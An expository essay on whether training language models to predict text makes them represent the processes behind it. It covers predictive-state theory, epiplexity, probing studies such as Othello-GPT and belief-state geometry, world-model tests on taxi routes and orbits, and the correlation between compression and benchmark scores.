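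Whether the smaller summary is enough depends on the network's design. Some networks carry a single internal state forward and update it with each new symbol. If that state loses the first bit, the network can't recover it and will have to guess the third. If such a network predicts perfectly at every step, its state must contain the full predictive state, because multiplying the next-symbol probabilities together gives the probability of any longer future. Transformers, the networks behind nearly all current language models, can look back at earlier tokens, so a transformer can predict the second bit without using the first, then retrieve the first to predict the third.

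Gao, Dong and colleagues (2026) proved an extreme version of this in *Textual Belief States for World Models*. If a model writes a summary of the past but can still reread the past itself, it can predict perfectly even when the summary contains nothing. They also trained models on text-based games whose messages reveal only part of the game's state. Some models had to predict the next message from their own written summary alone, while others could also consult the full history. Both groups predicted about equally well, but the models that had to rely on their summaries wrote ones that matched the true state of the game up to 57 percent better.

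Sutskever's detective novel therefore doesn't require a transformer to have a suspect in mind at chapter two. The model can wait until the last page and assess the evidence then, unless earlier words also depend on who did it. (They often do, since an author who knows the answer writes the murderer's dialogue differently.)

### A process that leaves no trace

In other cases, the best possible predictor represents nothing about what produced the text. For example, a machine might have two hidden states and pick one with equal probability before each symbol, regardless of what came before. It prints H in one state and T in the other, so its output is statistically identical to fair coin flips. Every past leads to the same probabilities for the future, so there is only one predictive state, and a predictor that always gives H and T a probability of one half each is optimal at 1 bit per symbol.

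Each letter reveals which state the machine has just been in, but the optimal predictor doesn't represent the states because they make no difference to what comes next. The same would be true of a more elaborate process. If a person deliberated for an hour over each letter, and the choices were still independent and equally likely, the optimal predictor would not represent any of that deliberation.

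Much writing falls between the coin machine and the even process. If a farmer counts two flocks of sheep and records only "5 + 4 = 9", learning addition helps a model predict the text, but the text contains nothing about sheep. A writer's mood affects word after word, so encoding it also helps prediction. But a thought that changes no later word is like the coin machine's hidden state. So is the intended pronoun in one of Cheng and Cotterell's subtitles, if nothing afterwards depends on it.

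The claim that predicting text well requires representing what produced it should cover only causes whose effects on the text help to predict it. Even then, a predictor needs to distinguish two possible causes only if they lead to different probabilities for what follows.

### Causes and correlations

Shalizi and Crutchfield say that an optimal predictor's "causal states" are causal only in the weakest sense, in which one kind of event regularly follows another. According to *Causal blankets* (2020), causal states are guaranteed to show what would have happened under different circumstances only if we observe the whole system. If part of it is hidden, they show only what predicts what.

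Suppose someone records in a diary each day whether the barometer fell and then whether it rained, and the two always go together. In the real world, a drop in air pressure causes both. In an imaginary world where the barometer's needle makes it rain, the diary could be identical, and so could the best predictor of it. The two worlds differ in what would happen if someone pushed the needle down by hand, but the diary contains no record of anyone doing that.

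More data of the same kind wouldn't help. The most powerful predictor in theory is Solomonoff induction, which considers every program that could have produced the text and gives more weight to shorter ones. Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, explains that it predicts by averaging over these programs, without committing to any of them. No algorithm can carry it out exactly. For any source whose probabilities a program could compute, its total loss is at most a fixed number of bits more than that of a predictor that knew those probabilities from the start, however long the text. Yet no amount of diary text would let it rule out the magic barometer. Both explanations predict the diary equally well, so it can favor one over the other only because its program is shorter.

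Human writing is much more informative than the diary. People describe tapping barometers, testing drugs against placebos and replacing a fuse to see whether the light comes back on, and textbooks state which of two things causes the other. A language model can learn about causes from such passages, because predicting them requires predicting how experiments turn out. But it can learn this way only about experiments that someone has carried out or imagined and then written about.

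### Rare tokens and average loss

Training doesn't produce perfect predictors, and near-perfect ones have much more freedom in what they represent. Suppose some skill raises the probability a model gives to the right answer from 0.5 to 0.99, but is useful on only one token in 100,000. The skill reduces the loss on that token by log₂(0.99/0.5) ≈ 0.99 bits, which averages to about 0.00001 bits per token over all tokens. Two models could have the same loss to four decimal places even if one had the skill and the other could only guess between two answers.

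A general rule gives the limits of what a good average can guarantee. If a model's loss is ε bits per token above the lowest possible, and positions of a certain kind make up a fraction f of the text, then

average excess loss at those positions ≤ ε / f.

The rule holds because no model can beat the true probabilities on average at any kind of position, so a model can't offset poor predictions in one place by beating the minimum elsewhere. If a model averages 0.01 bits per token above the minimum, its average excess is at most 0.1 bits at positions that make up a tenth of the text, so its predictions there must be nearly right. At positions that make up one token in 100,000, the limit is 1,000 bits, which is no constraint because even a model that gives the right answer a one-in-a-million chance loses only 20 bits.

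In a trillion tokens of training text, the skill would be useful ten million times and would save nearly ten million bits in total, or about 1.2 megabytes. Including the skill shortens the two-part description if the skill takes less than that to describe, so an ideal compressor would include many rare skills. But the network is trained on the text in batches. A batch of a million tokens would contain about ten places where the skill helps, and their effect on the network competes with that of all the other tokens.

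This calculation treats the skill in isolation, which can overstate the difficulty. If keeping track of who knows what helps a model predict mysteries, court reports, gossip and contract disputes, the many small reductions in loss add up. Low average loss depends least on abilities that are both rarely needed and unlike any others, such as counting a row of 300 identical letters.

### Structure that is too hard to find

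Some text has a simple cause that no practical predictor can exploit, however common the text is in the data. A pseudorandom generator is a short program that stretches a random seed into a much longer string of bits. The seed determines every bit, but no efficient algorithm can distinguish the bits from coin tosses. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Such generators exist if one-way functions do, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Modern cryptography depends on one-way functions, and most experts believe they exist, but nobody has proved it.

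Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026), in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, used pseudorandom generators to work out exactly how prediction and compression are related. Arithmetic coding was already known to turn any predictor into a compressor. To turn a compressor into a predictor, Delétang and colleagues counted the bits each continuation would add, but this method introduces a small error at every token. A compressor that adds whole numbers of bits can represent odds of 1 to 1 or 2 to 1 but not 3 to 2. For a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time, even the better choice, 2 to 1, takes 0.014 more bits per toss than the true odds would.

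Mazor and colleagues found a conversion that avoids these accumulating errors, but it works only for compressors that preserve alphabetical order, meaning that if one text comes before another, its compressed version does too. They toss a fair coin repeatedly and decompress the resulting string of bits. A text whose code is ten bits long then comes up with a probability of at least 1 in 1,024, so the texts with short codes are the probable ones. Predicting the next token requires adding up the probabilities of all the texts that begin a certain way. If the compressor preserves order, these texts sit side by side, like the dictionary words that begin with "pre", and one only needs to find where the group starts and ends. Otherwise they could be scattered throughout an extremely long list.

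They also proved that, if one-way functions exist, the condition about order is necessary. Their example is a generator's output followed by the seed that produced it. With a seed of 1,000 random bits and an output of 2,000, the text is 3,000 bits long. A compressor needs to keep only the last 1,000 bits, because anyone who has the seed can run the generator and recover the rest. No compressor can do better. But a model that reads from left to right has to predict the output before it sees the seed, and no efficient model can do much better than guess, so it uses nearly 2,000 bits on the output. If one-way functions don't exist, any good compressor can be turned into a predictor that is almost as good.

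Shalizi and Crutchfield had already remarked in 1999 that the ability to predict implies the ability to compress, "but not vice versa". For the compression argument, the result means that a predictor may not be able to find a text's short explanation even if one exists. The order of the text also matters, because the same example becomes easy to predict when the seed comes first.

It is a separate question how much ordinary text is like this. Encrypted messages and randomly generated passwords are, and a language model has to treat them as noise. But people write most text for other people to understand, so they have a reason to give it structure that readers can work out. The theorem proves that efficient predictors cannot recover some kinds of structure, but it does not establish whether thoughts or plots are among them.

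### What a limited predictor learns

Standard information theory doesn't distinguish between a regularity that a predictor can find and one that would take longer than the age of the universe. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, proposed a measure that does. They start from the two-part description length but allow only programs that run within a time limit T. Let P* be the program that minimizes

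|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the length of the program in bits and the second term is its expected loss on the data X. The length of P* is the "epiplexity" of the data, the amount of structure that a predictor with this much time can usefully extract. The expected loss of P* is the time-bounded entropy, which is how much still looks random to such a predictor. The output of a pseudorandom generator has almost no epiplexity and nearly the maximum time-bounded entropy, even though a short program and a small seed produced all of it.

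The simplicity of a generating process is a poor guide to how much a network will learn about it. Finzi and colleagues illustrated this with cellular automata, which are rows of cells that repeatedly turn on or off according to a fixed rule about each cell and its two neighbours. They trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 updates from the starting row, and compared three rules that are about equally simple to write down. Under rule 15, the models quickly learned to predict perfectly, because there was little to learn. Under rule 30, they made no progress, and the result looked like pure noise. Under rule 54, their predictions kept improving with more computation, and they extracted a lot of structure.

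A predictor with limited computing power may also learn things that are not in the generating process. In Conway's Game of Life, cells on a grid follow a few simple rules, and patterns called gliders move across the grid. The rules refer only to cells. A predictor with unlimited computing power could predict everything by applying them, but one with less does better to learn how gliders move. Similarly, a language model might represent moods, plots and alliances without representing anything about the brain cells that produced the text. This suggests a more accurate version of the representation claim, that a predictor comes to encode whatever features of its source help it predict, and these need not be the parts the source is made of.

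Predicting a text can also require reasoning that producing it did not. Finzi and colleagues point out that the author of a mystery like Sutskever's can choose the murderer first and then plant the clues, while the reader has to work backwards from them. In a simple test of this idea, a program made up a table of the probabilities that each of eight symbols follows each of the others, and used it to generate a sequence of 512 symbols. The model saw the table with some entries missing, followed by the sequence. The program only had to look up entries in the table. To predict as well as possible, the model had to look up the entries it could see and estimate the missing ones from the sequence so far. Its final loss matched the theoretical value for doing both. During training, it learned to use the table before it learned to estimate the missing entries.

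In a harder version, they hid some of the starting cells of a rule 30 automaton and had a model predict the row after four updates. The loss again fell to the lowest possible value, but the computation needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as one would expect if the model were in effect trying every combination. A model can therefore learn to work backwards when there is a shortcut, but without one the computation can become impractical.

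Finzi and colleagues also trained models on chess games written in two ways, with the final position after the moves or before them. A model can work out the final position by following the moves, but predicting moves that will lead to a given position is harder. The models given the position first had a higher loss but also learned more structure, as estimated by epiplexity. Finzi and colleagues suggest that this structure includes a deeper grasp of the board. However, epiplexity measures only the amount of structure a model has extracted, not what that structure is or whether it would help with anything else.

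### Different insides with the same loss

Networks that predict equally well can differ internally, and some of these differences affect only how the networks encode information, not which information they contain. If one network's internal activations are twice as large as another's, and the weights that turn them into probabilities are half as large, the two make identical predictions. Hong (2026), in *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models*, notes that the same is true of any reversible change of coordinates, such as a rotation, as long as the final step undoes it.

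Other differences matter more. Hong describes a network whose internal state has two parts, one that contains everything needed to predict the next token and another that the final step does not use. The unused part can drift at random without affecting predictions while the network reads real text, so the loss on that text does not reveal the drift. But some newer systems run their internal state forward for several steps before producing another token, and the drift then builds up.

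When a network's predictions are imperfect, you also can't tell from the loss what is missing. Chedid splits the excess loss into two parts, the information missing from the internal representation and the error in how the network uses the information it still has. In the even process, a network that never tracks parity and uses only the frequency of 1s has a loss of at least 0.918 bits per symbol. A network that tracks parity perfectly also has a loss of 0.918 bits if its final step ignores parity and always gives 1 a probability of two thirds. Dai and Fan found something close to the second case in real models, where the early layers still carried a signal of the number of letters after the models' answers had become wrong.

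A high loss is therefore weak evidence that a network has failed to encode something, and a low average loss is weak evidence that it has encoded anything rare. Finding out what a network encodes requires examining its activations, as researchers have done with small transformers trained on processes whose predictive states are known.

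## What researchers have found inside trained predictors

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called activations. To find out whether the activations contain a particular fact, researchers usually train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the fact from the activations alone. For example, they might run thousands of sentences through a language model, label each sentence as past or present tense, train the probe on most of them and test it on the rest. If the probe does well on the test sentences, the activations contain information about tense.

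### What a probe can show

The simplest probes are linear, meaning they multiply each activation by a fixed weight and add up the results. Other probes are small neural networks, and their success is harder to interpret because they can compute some of the answer themselves. A list of chess moves determines the position on the board, so a powerful probe could extract the moves from the activations and work out the position, even if the network never had. To check for this, researchers train the same kind of probe on a network with random settings. If it does just as well there, its success is not evidence of what the trained network learned.

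A successful probe also doesn't show that the network uses the information. A car engine's temperature roughly indicates how long it has been running, but the car doesn't use it to measure time. Dai and Fan's models, for example, miscounted letters even though their early layers still carried a signal of the correct count.

An intervention can show whether the network uses the information. Researchers alter the activations so that the probe gives a different reading, then let the network finish its computation. If the output changes to fit the new reading, the network uses the information that the probe reads from those activations.

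### A board learned from lists of moves

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) used both methods on a network that predicts moves in the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so its current colour may depend on much of the game so far.

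Othello-GPT is an eight-layer transformer that learned to predict the next move in a game from the earlier ones. Each move was one of 60 tokens, such as "A4", and each token was initially represented by a random list of numbers. The data did not explicitly include the fact that A4 is next to B4, or that there was a board at all. One version trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, and another on about 112,000 games from human championships.

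In games it had not seen, the top prediction of the version trained on random games was an illegal move only 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. For the championship version, the figure was 5 percent. Li and colleagues also trained a network on games that used only three of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still only 0.02 percent, so it can't have been relying on memorized games.

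They then trained probes to read whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong at least 20 percent of the time, not much better than on a network with random weights. But at the network's best layer, probes with one extra layer were wrong only 1.7 percent of the time, compared with about 26 percent on a random network, so the probe's own computing power doesn't explain the result.

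Li and colleagues changed the network's activations until the probe read one disc as the opposite colour. They then compared the network's most probable moves with the legal moves on the altered board. If that board had ten legal moves, for example, they took the network's top ten and counted how many were illegal and how many legal ones were missing. The network averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. The method worked just as well on boards that no legal game can reach. The network's training included no game that led to such a board, so it must have been computing the legal moves from its record of the squares.

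Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network's record of the board was simpler than it had seemed. The network mainly encodes whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white, presumably because the rules are the same for both players and one set of computations can serve both. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" or "empty" was up to 99.6 percent accurate, against 75 percent for a linear probe for colours. Adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations was enough to change one player's disc into the other's in this record, with an average of 0.10 errors, or to remove it, with an average of 0.02.

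The finding holds across several networks. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. Using a method that needs no labelled examples, the researchers recovered the board with up to 99 percent accuracy. They also found that the models had learned similar features of the board.

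### How the network works out the board

The strongest objection to Othello-GPT as a model of the game is that it works out the board using a large collection of narrow rules, according to a later analysis cited in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025). One of these rules marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's if A4 was the last move and B4 and C4 are occupied. A person would learn a single rule about trapped discs and use it in every direction from every square.

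Nanda and colleagues also found signs that the network uses several methods at once. From about halfway through a game, it often computes the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board, and more often towards the end. Most of the few squares still empty by then are legal moves, so the network may not need the complete board to find them. But altering the network's internal board in late positions still changed the predicted moves correctly, with an average of only 0.11 errors, so the network was still using that board.

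Othello-GPT therefore uses a single record of the board for prediction, but computes that record with many local rules. The compression argument explains why the network has the record, but it explains the local rules less well, because the shortest description of Othello would state the rule about trapped discs once. However, the obvious short program replays the game one move at a time. A network with eight layers can't perform 60 such steps in sequence, so using many local rules may be close to the best it can do.

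### Hidden states that a predictor can only estimate

A list of Othello moves completely determines the board, but readers of ordinary text usually have to judge what is likely, such as whether a narrator is probably lying. The theory of predictive states covers this kind of uncertainty. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested whether transformers learn the states it describes.

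The best predictor of a source with hidden states keeps a probability for each state and updates these probabilities after every symbol. Suppose a machine prints a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. An observer who starts watching at an unknown moment gives each of the three steps a 1/3 probability of coming next. The first symbol is a 1. The second step always prints a 1 and the random step does so half the time, so the symbol is twice as likely to have come from the second step as from the random one. The random step therefore has a 2/3 probability of coming next. If the next symbol is a 0, it is equally likely to be the random bit or the fixed 0, so the symbol after it is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1.

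After seeing 1 and 0, the observer considers 0 and 1 equally likely to come next, just as at the start. But the observer now knows that the next symbol isn't the random bit. A predictor that kept only the odds for the next symbol would lose this information, which helps predict later symbols.

Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on sources like this. One source had three hidden states, so a predictor's probabilities for the three states can be plotted as a point inside a triangle. As the best predictor reads more text, its points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The researchers fitted a linear map from the 64 activations at the transformer's final layer to the triangle, and the mapped activations reproduced the fractal. The pattern emerged gradually during training. A map fitted to 20 percent of the inputs also worked for the other 80 percent,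 and shuffling which point went with which input made the pattern disappear.

Another source was the process that prints two random bits and then a third that depends on whether they match. The best predictor of this process has 36 different sets of probabilities, many of which give the same odds for the next bit. The distances between these sets matched the distances between the network's representations of them with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit. For distances based only on the odds for the next bit, the R² was 0.31. The network had therefore kept information about later bits, although a transformer could have looked back for it when needed. Only the layers together contained all of this information.

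These results are the closest match so far between the mathematics of prediction and the inside of a trained network. But they come from sources with three to five hidden states and two or three symbols, while a language model has tens of thousands of tokens. Shai and colleagues point out that natural language would require far more probabilities than a network has activations, so a language model could keep only a compressed version, and nobody knows what the compression would discard. They also did not intervene on the activations, so they showed that the probabilities are present but not that the network updates or uses them as the theory describes. Another researcher built a transformer by hand that predicts the two-bit process perfectly without encoding the probabilities in this linear way. Perfect prediction therefore doesn't require the linear form, though training tends to produce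 it.

### Tracing steps in a production model

Researchers studying a commercial language model don't know in advance which hidden states to look for. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight model. They replaced part of the network with a trained substitute that has 30 million "features", only a few of which are active on any one input. People can label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. The researchers then traced which features made which others more active, and tested this account by intervening in the original model.

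Asked to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model wrote "Austin". The tracing found an intermediate step that the model would not need if it had only memorized that Dallas and Austin go together. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a sentence about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento". A more direct route from Dallas to Austin was also active, so the model used both reasoning and a shortcut.

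The researchers also found that the model plans rhymes. Given a line of verse ending in "grab it", it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the first word of the new line. When the researchers suppressed these features at the line break and activated one for "green", the new line ended in "green" instead. The same intervention at any other token had no effect. Poets often choose a rhyme before writing the line that leads up to it, so anticipating the rhyme should help a system predict poems well.

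Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter. They found planned words in about half of the poems. Their substitute for the original network also reproduces it imperfectly. The results therefore show that such mechanisms exist in the model, but not how common they are. Claude 3.5 Haiku has also gone through post-training, so the experiments can't show that training on prediction alone produced the mechanisms.

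### A street map that does not fit together

A network can seem to have learned the rules of its domain when it has learned almost nothing. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue that checking single moves is therefore a poor way to test for a world model. Their example is a game like Connect 4, in which players drop discs into seven columns and a column is a legal choice until it is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high and play continues until all are full, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal choice in more than 99 percent of positions without keeping any record of the board.

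Their own tests check directions further ahead. If two routes through a city lead to the same intersection, a driver can continue from there in the same ways after either one. A model with a coherent map should therefore allow the same onward directions after both routes, and different onward directions after routes that lead to different places.

Vafa and colleagues took the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan and represented the streets as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way links. They trained transformers on routes written as compass directions. One data set contained the shortest routes, another contained the shortest routes after random changes to street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third contained routes that wandered at random. After training, they tested the models on detours by replacing some of a model's turns with other legal turns chosen at random.

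| Training routes | Accuracy of a probe for the current intersection | Pairs of routes to the same place treated alike | Valid routes without detours | Valid routes with detours at 10% of turns | Valid routes with detours at 50% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 10% | 99% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, with traffic | 92% | 5% | 96% | 3% | 0% |
| Random wandering | 99% | 50% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

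The model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route between new pairs of places 97 percent of the time. A linear probe could usually identify the current location from the model's internal state. Yet the model nearly always treated two routes to the same place differently, and it rarely recovered from detours.

The researchers also tried to draw the map implied by each model's directions. Even for the model trained on random wandering, the map had streets pointing in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. Occasional mistakes by a model with a good map could conceivably have caused this, so they added errors at the same rate to directions from the real map. The map they drew from those altered directions was much closer to Manhattan.

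Defenders of the compression argument can best reply that a data set of shortest routes never shows what to do after a wrong turn. A model could predict such data perfectly and still be unable to handle detours, just as a perfect predictor of the even process can do anything after the impossible sequence 010. It would also give almost no probability to legal but roundabout turns, so it would seem to have an incomplete map on some of Vafa and colleagues' tests. This reply doesn't work for the model trained on random routes, which show the streets from every direction. That model distinguished different places almost perfectly and handled most detours, but it still failed to recognize half of the pairs of routes that led to the same place.

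### Orbits without gravity

Astronomers could predict the planets' positions well with Kepler's ellipses before Newton explained the orbits with gravity. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues asked whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's physics. They proposed judging a network by how it generalizes from a few examples of a new task. A network that represents a planet's position, speed and mass should easily learn simple functions of these quantities.

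They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the paths of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions were nearly perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. Then they trained it further to output the force of gravity on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. The network's answers were poor. A program that searches for formulas found that they followed a different false law in each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)). When the researchers gave a simple method the true positions, speeds and masses, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

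One objection is that a predictor doesn't need the force to know where a planet will be. The force also depends on the planet's mass, and in the main simulation that mass had almost no effect on the planet's path, so even an ideal predictor couldn't have worked out the mass from the orbit. Vafa and colleagues partly dealt with this by giving the network two of the true forces in every system they tested, which left only the effect of distance to work out. They also tried two-body systems with both masses drawn from the same range, and got another false law.

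They found a similar gap in Othello. When they trained a network further to output the board, it often got squares wrong, but the incorrect board frequently had the same legal next moves as the correct one. The network had learned enough about the board to predict legal next moves. Some knowledge did transfer, though. A transformer first trained to predict moves reached 95.6 percent accuracy when it was then trained to identify which player had more discs, compared with 75.4 percent for one trained from scratch.

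### Repairing the orbit model

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made each interval a token. The network starts with an unrelated random list of numbers for each token, so it has to learn that interval 3,500 is next to interval 3,501. Liu and colleagues examined the trained network and found that it had learned this only roughly. A circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. Because gravity depends on distance, a network that can't measure distance accurately has little chance of finding the law of gravity.

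The researchers replaced the tokens with ordinary numerical coordinates. Small errors then built up as the network predicted step after step, sometimes sending the predicted planet into the sun. To teach the network to recover from these errors, the researchers added noise to its inputs during training. With this change, it predicted orbits better than the versions with tokens.

What it learned depended on how far back it could look. With 100 past positions, linear probes could read the size and shape of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.998, but the force less well, at about 0.9. With only the last two positions, the results were reversed, and the R² for the force rose to 0.999. Simple physics explains why. If r₀ and r₁ are the last two positions and Δt is the time between them, the next position is approximately

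r₂ ≈ 2r₁ − r₀ + a(Δt)².

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line. The remaining term contains the acceleration a, which gravity determines. A network given only two positions therefore has to compute something very close to the force, while one given a hundred can fit an ellipse to them and follow it.

The network that fitted ellipses predicted better, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Choosing the network with the lowest error would have meant choosing Kepler's laws over Newton's. Both correctly describe a lone planet, but only Newton's would still apply if a second star passed by. Liu and colleagues suggest that a predictor needs laws like Newton's to handle situations unlike its training data, though they didn't test this.

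Liu and colleagues ran a simpler experiment than the original, with a sun of fixed mass and a single time interval between observations. They also relied on probes, so they haven't shown that the network uses the force it encodes or that it would learn new physics tasks more easily. Their result shows that the original failure was not a general limit on transformers. But they changed the inputs, the way they scored predictions and the amount of history available, so their result doesn't show whether ordinary next-token training would overcome the failure.

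### The same picture from different networks

Kumar and colleagues argue that a network's representations may be badly organized even when its output is perfect. They used very small networks that take a pixel's coordinates and return its colour. Running such a network on every pixel produces a picture, and researchers can also draw a picture of what each neuron does.

One network came from Picbreeder, a website that showed visitors 15 pictures at a time and let them choose which ones to "breed". Nobody set a target, but over many generations the visitors arrived at a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues then used gradient descent, the usual method, to train another network to reproduce the skull, and the two pictures look identical.

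Inside the Picbreeder network, the picture of the skull has left-right symmetry from an early layer onwards, and separate neurons handle features such as the eyes and mouth. Changing one connection can open the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained network, symmetry appears only at the final layer, and changing a connection distorts the picture in ways that don't correspond to meaningful changes in a face. The researchers looked for hidden order by viewing the activations in other coordinates, but the network still appeared tangled.

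This is a clear example of two networks with the same loss and very different internal structure, but it is weak evidence about language models. The trained network was trained on every pixel of the one picture it had to reproduce, so a rule that also applied to other faces would not have helped it. A language model keeps getting new text, and a general rule reduces its loss on all of it. Kumar and colleagues accept that training on a great many skulls might lead a network to learn symmetry, although it might only add more separate rules. They think the order of learning matters too. Picbreeder's visitors found symmetry long before they found a skull, whereas a language model is trained on arithmetic and calculus together and may learn a separate way of adding for each.

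### Coherent models and collections of rules

The variety of the training data seems to matter a great deal. Vafa and colleagues applied their tests to the two versions of Othello-GPT. The version trained on random games did well and kept playing almost perfectly when they forced it to make unplanned moves. The version trained on championship games did badly on the tests and failed as soon as its moves were changed. Experts avoid most legal moves, so their games rarely reach the positions where tracking the board incorrectly would lead to a wrong prediction.

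The version trained on random games also had far more games to train on, so quantity may explain some of the difference. The taxi routes help separate the effect of quantity from that of randomness. The data set with simulated traffic was about 14 times the size of the one with shortest routes, and the network trained on it was much larger, but it was no better at recognizing the same place or handling detours. There were less than three times as many random routes as routes with traffic, and the network trained on them was the same size, but it did far better.

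This fits the mathematics of prediction, because training corrects a false map only where it leads to worse predictions, and varied data contains more such cases. But varied data didn't completely correct the street map, so we can't assume that adding more will always do so.

Training conditions also matter. Limiting the orbit network to two positions led it to encode forces, and Gao and colleagues' models summarized a game more accurately when they couldn't reread its history. Both restrictions removed an easier way to predict, and the taxi and Othello networks had no such restriction.

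A collection of local rules can form a world model. Othello-GPT's rules combine to represent a single board, which the network uses to choose legal moves even in positions that could never arise in a real game. A better test than the tidiness of the rules is whether different routes to the same situation lead to the same internal state, and whether changing that state has the right effects everywhere. Othello-GPT trained on random games comes close to passing, while the network trained on shortest taxi routes fails.

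### From toy domains to language models

The toy experiments show that training on prediction alone can produce a representation of what lies behind the data, since the Othello networks had no other training. They also show that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee a coherent representation. It is harder to say where a large language model falls between these results, because no one can list the true states behind ordinary text.

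A language model's training data resemble both kinds of toy data. Like the taxi drivers and champions, people who write have a purpose, so some possible situations hardly ever appear in text. But people also describe mistakes, argue with each other and approach the same subject from many directions. A language model probably represents a topic more coherently if many people discuss it in different ways than if textbooks always present it in the same order.

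Direct tests on large models have given mixed results. Vafa and colleagues gave several models puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues determined the seating. But different sets of clues can be equivalent, meaning that they leave the same arrangements possible. For example, "A is in seat 1 and B is in seat 2" describes the same seating as "B is in seat 2 and C is in seat 3". When the researchers asked which further statements would be consistent with equivalent sets, GPT-4 treated the sets alike only 21 percent of the time.

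In 2025, Vafa and colleagues tested OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on five simulated orbits. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, but didn't tell it that the numbers were forces. Most of the models' estimates for the other positions were poor, and the formulas that fitted those estimates were not Newton's law. That law certainly appeared many times in the training data of all three models, so they failed to recognize where it applied. The test was small, and none of the three models is current.

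Larger models have also overcome some inconsistencies, but their better answers don't show what changed inside them. In Kumar and colleagues' trials, GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers but got the same sum wrong with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 got both right. It may have developed one method of adding for all objects, or it may have separate methods that now cover more of them. Researchers could test this by altering the activations involved in adding pencils and checking whether the same change affects the sum of chickens. A model may also use a mix of methods. Kumar and colleagues note that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 partly by a rule of thumb about numbers near 40 and 50.

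## Whether lower prediction error brings greater ability

Researchers can also test the compression argument without looking inside a model. If the argument is right, models that compress text better should answer more questions correctly, write better programs and solve harder problems.

### Thirty-one models and twelve benchmarks

Early tests of this prediction mostly compared versions of one model at different points in training, or models from one family. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, were the first to look for a straight-line relation across models from many developers, with different designs and training data. They compared 31 public models on 12 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and used the average score as a stand-in for intelligence.

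The benchmarks covered knowledge and common sense, programming, and mathematics. For each area, Huang and colleagues collected roughly 100 million characters of similar text: web pages, Python code and mathematics papers. They chose the newest text available so that the models were unlikely to have trained on it. They tested only base models, and measured compression in bits per character because models divide text into tokens differently.

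The models that needed fewer bits scored higher, and the relation was nearly linear. Falcon 7B, for example, needed 0.649 bits per character for the web pages and averaged 47.9 percent on the knowledge benchmarks, while Llama 2 70B needed 0.527 bits and averaged 63.1 percent. Over all three areas together, the correlation was −0.93, where −1 would mean that every model lay on a downward-sloping line. The models' average scores were typically about 3 percentage points from the line, and rewording the questions can easily change a score by that much.

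Four of the benchmarks are close to tests of prediction, because the researchers calculate the probability the model assigns to each possible answer and take the most probable as its choice. A correlation with compression is less surprising on these, but it was just as strong on some benchmarks where models had to write their answers, including −0.95 for both a trivia quiz and a set of data-science programming tasks.

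### What the straight line leaves open

A developer with more computing power and better data can train a model that both compresses better and scores higher, so the correlation doesn't show that every way of lowering the loss would raise the scores equally. This is less of a problem than it would be in most studies, because base models are trained by lowering their prediction loss and any abilities they have must have come from that, although two base models can reach the same loss with different abilities.

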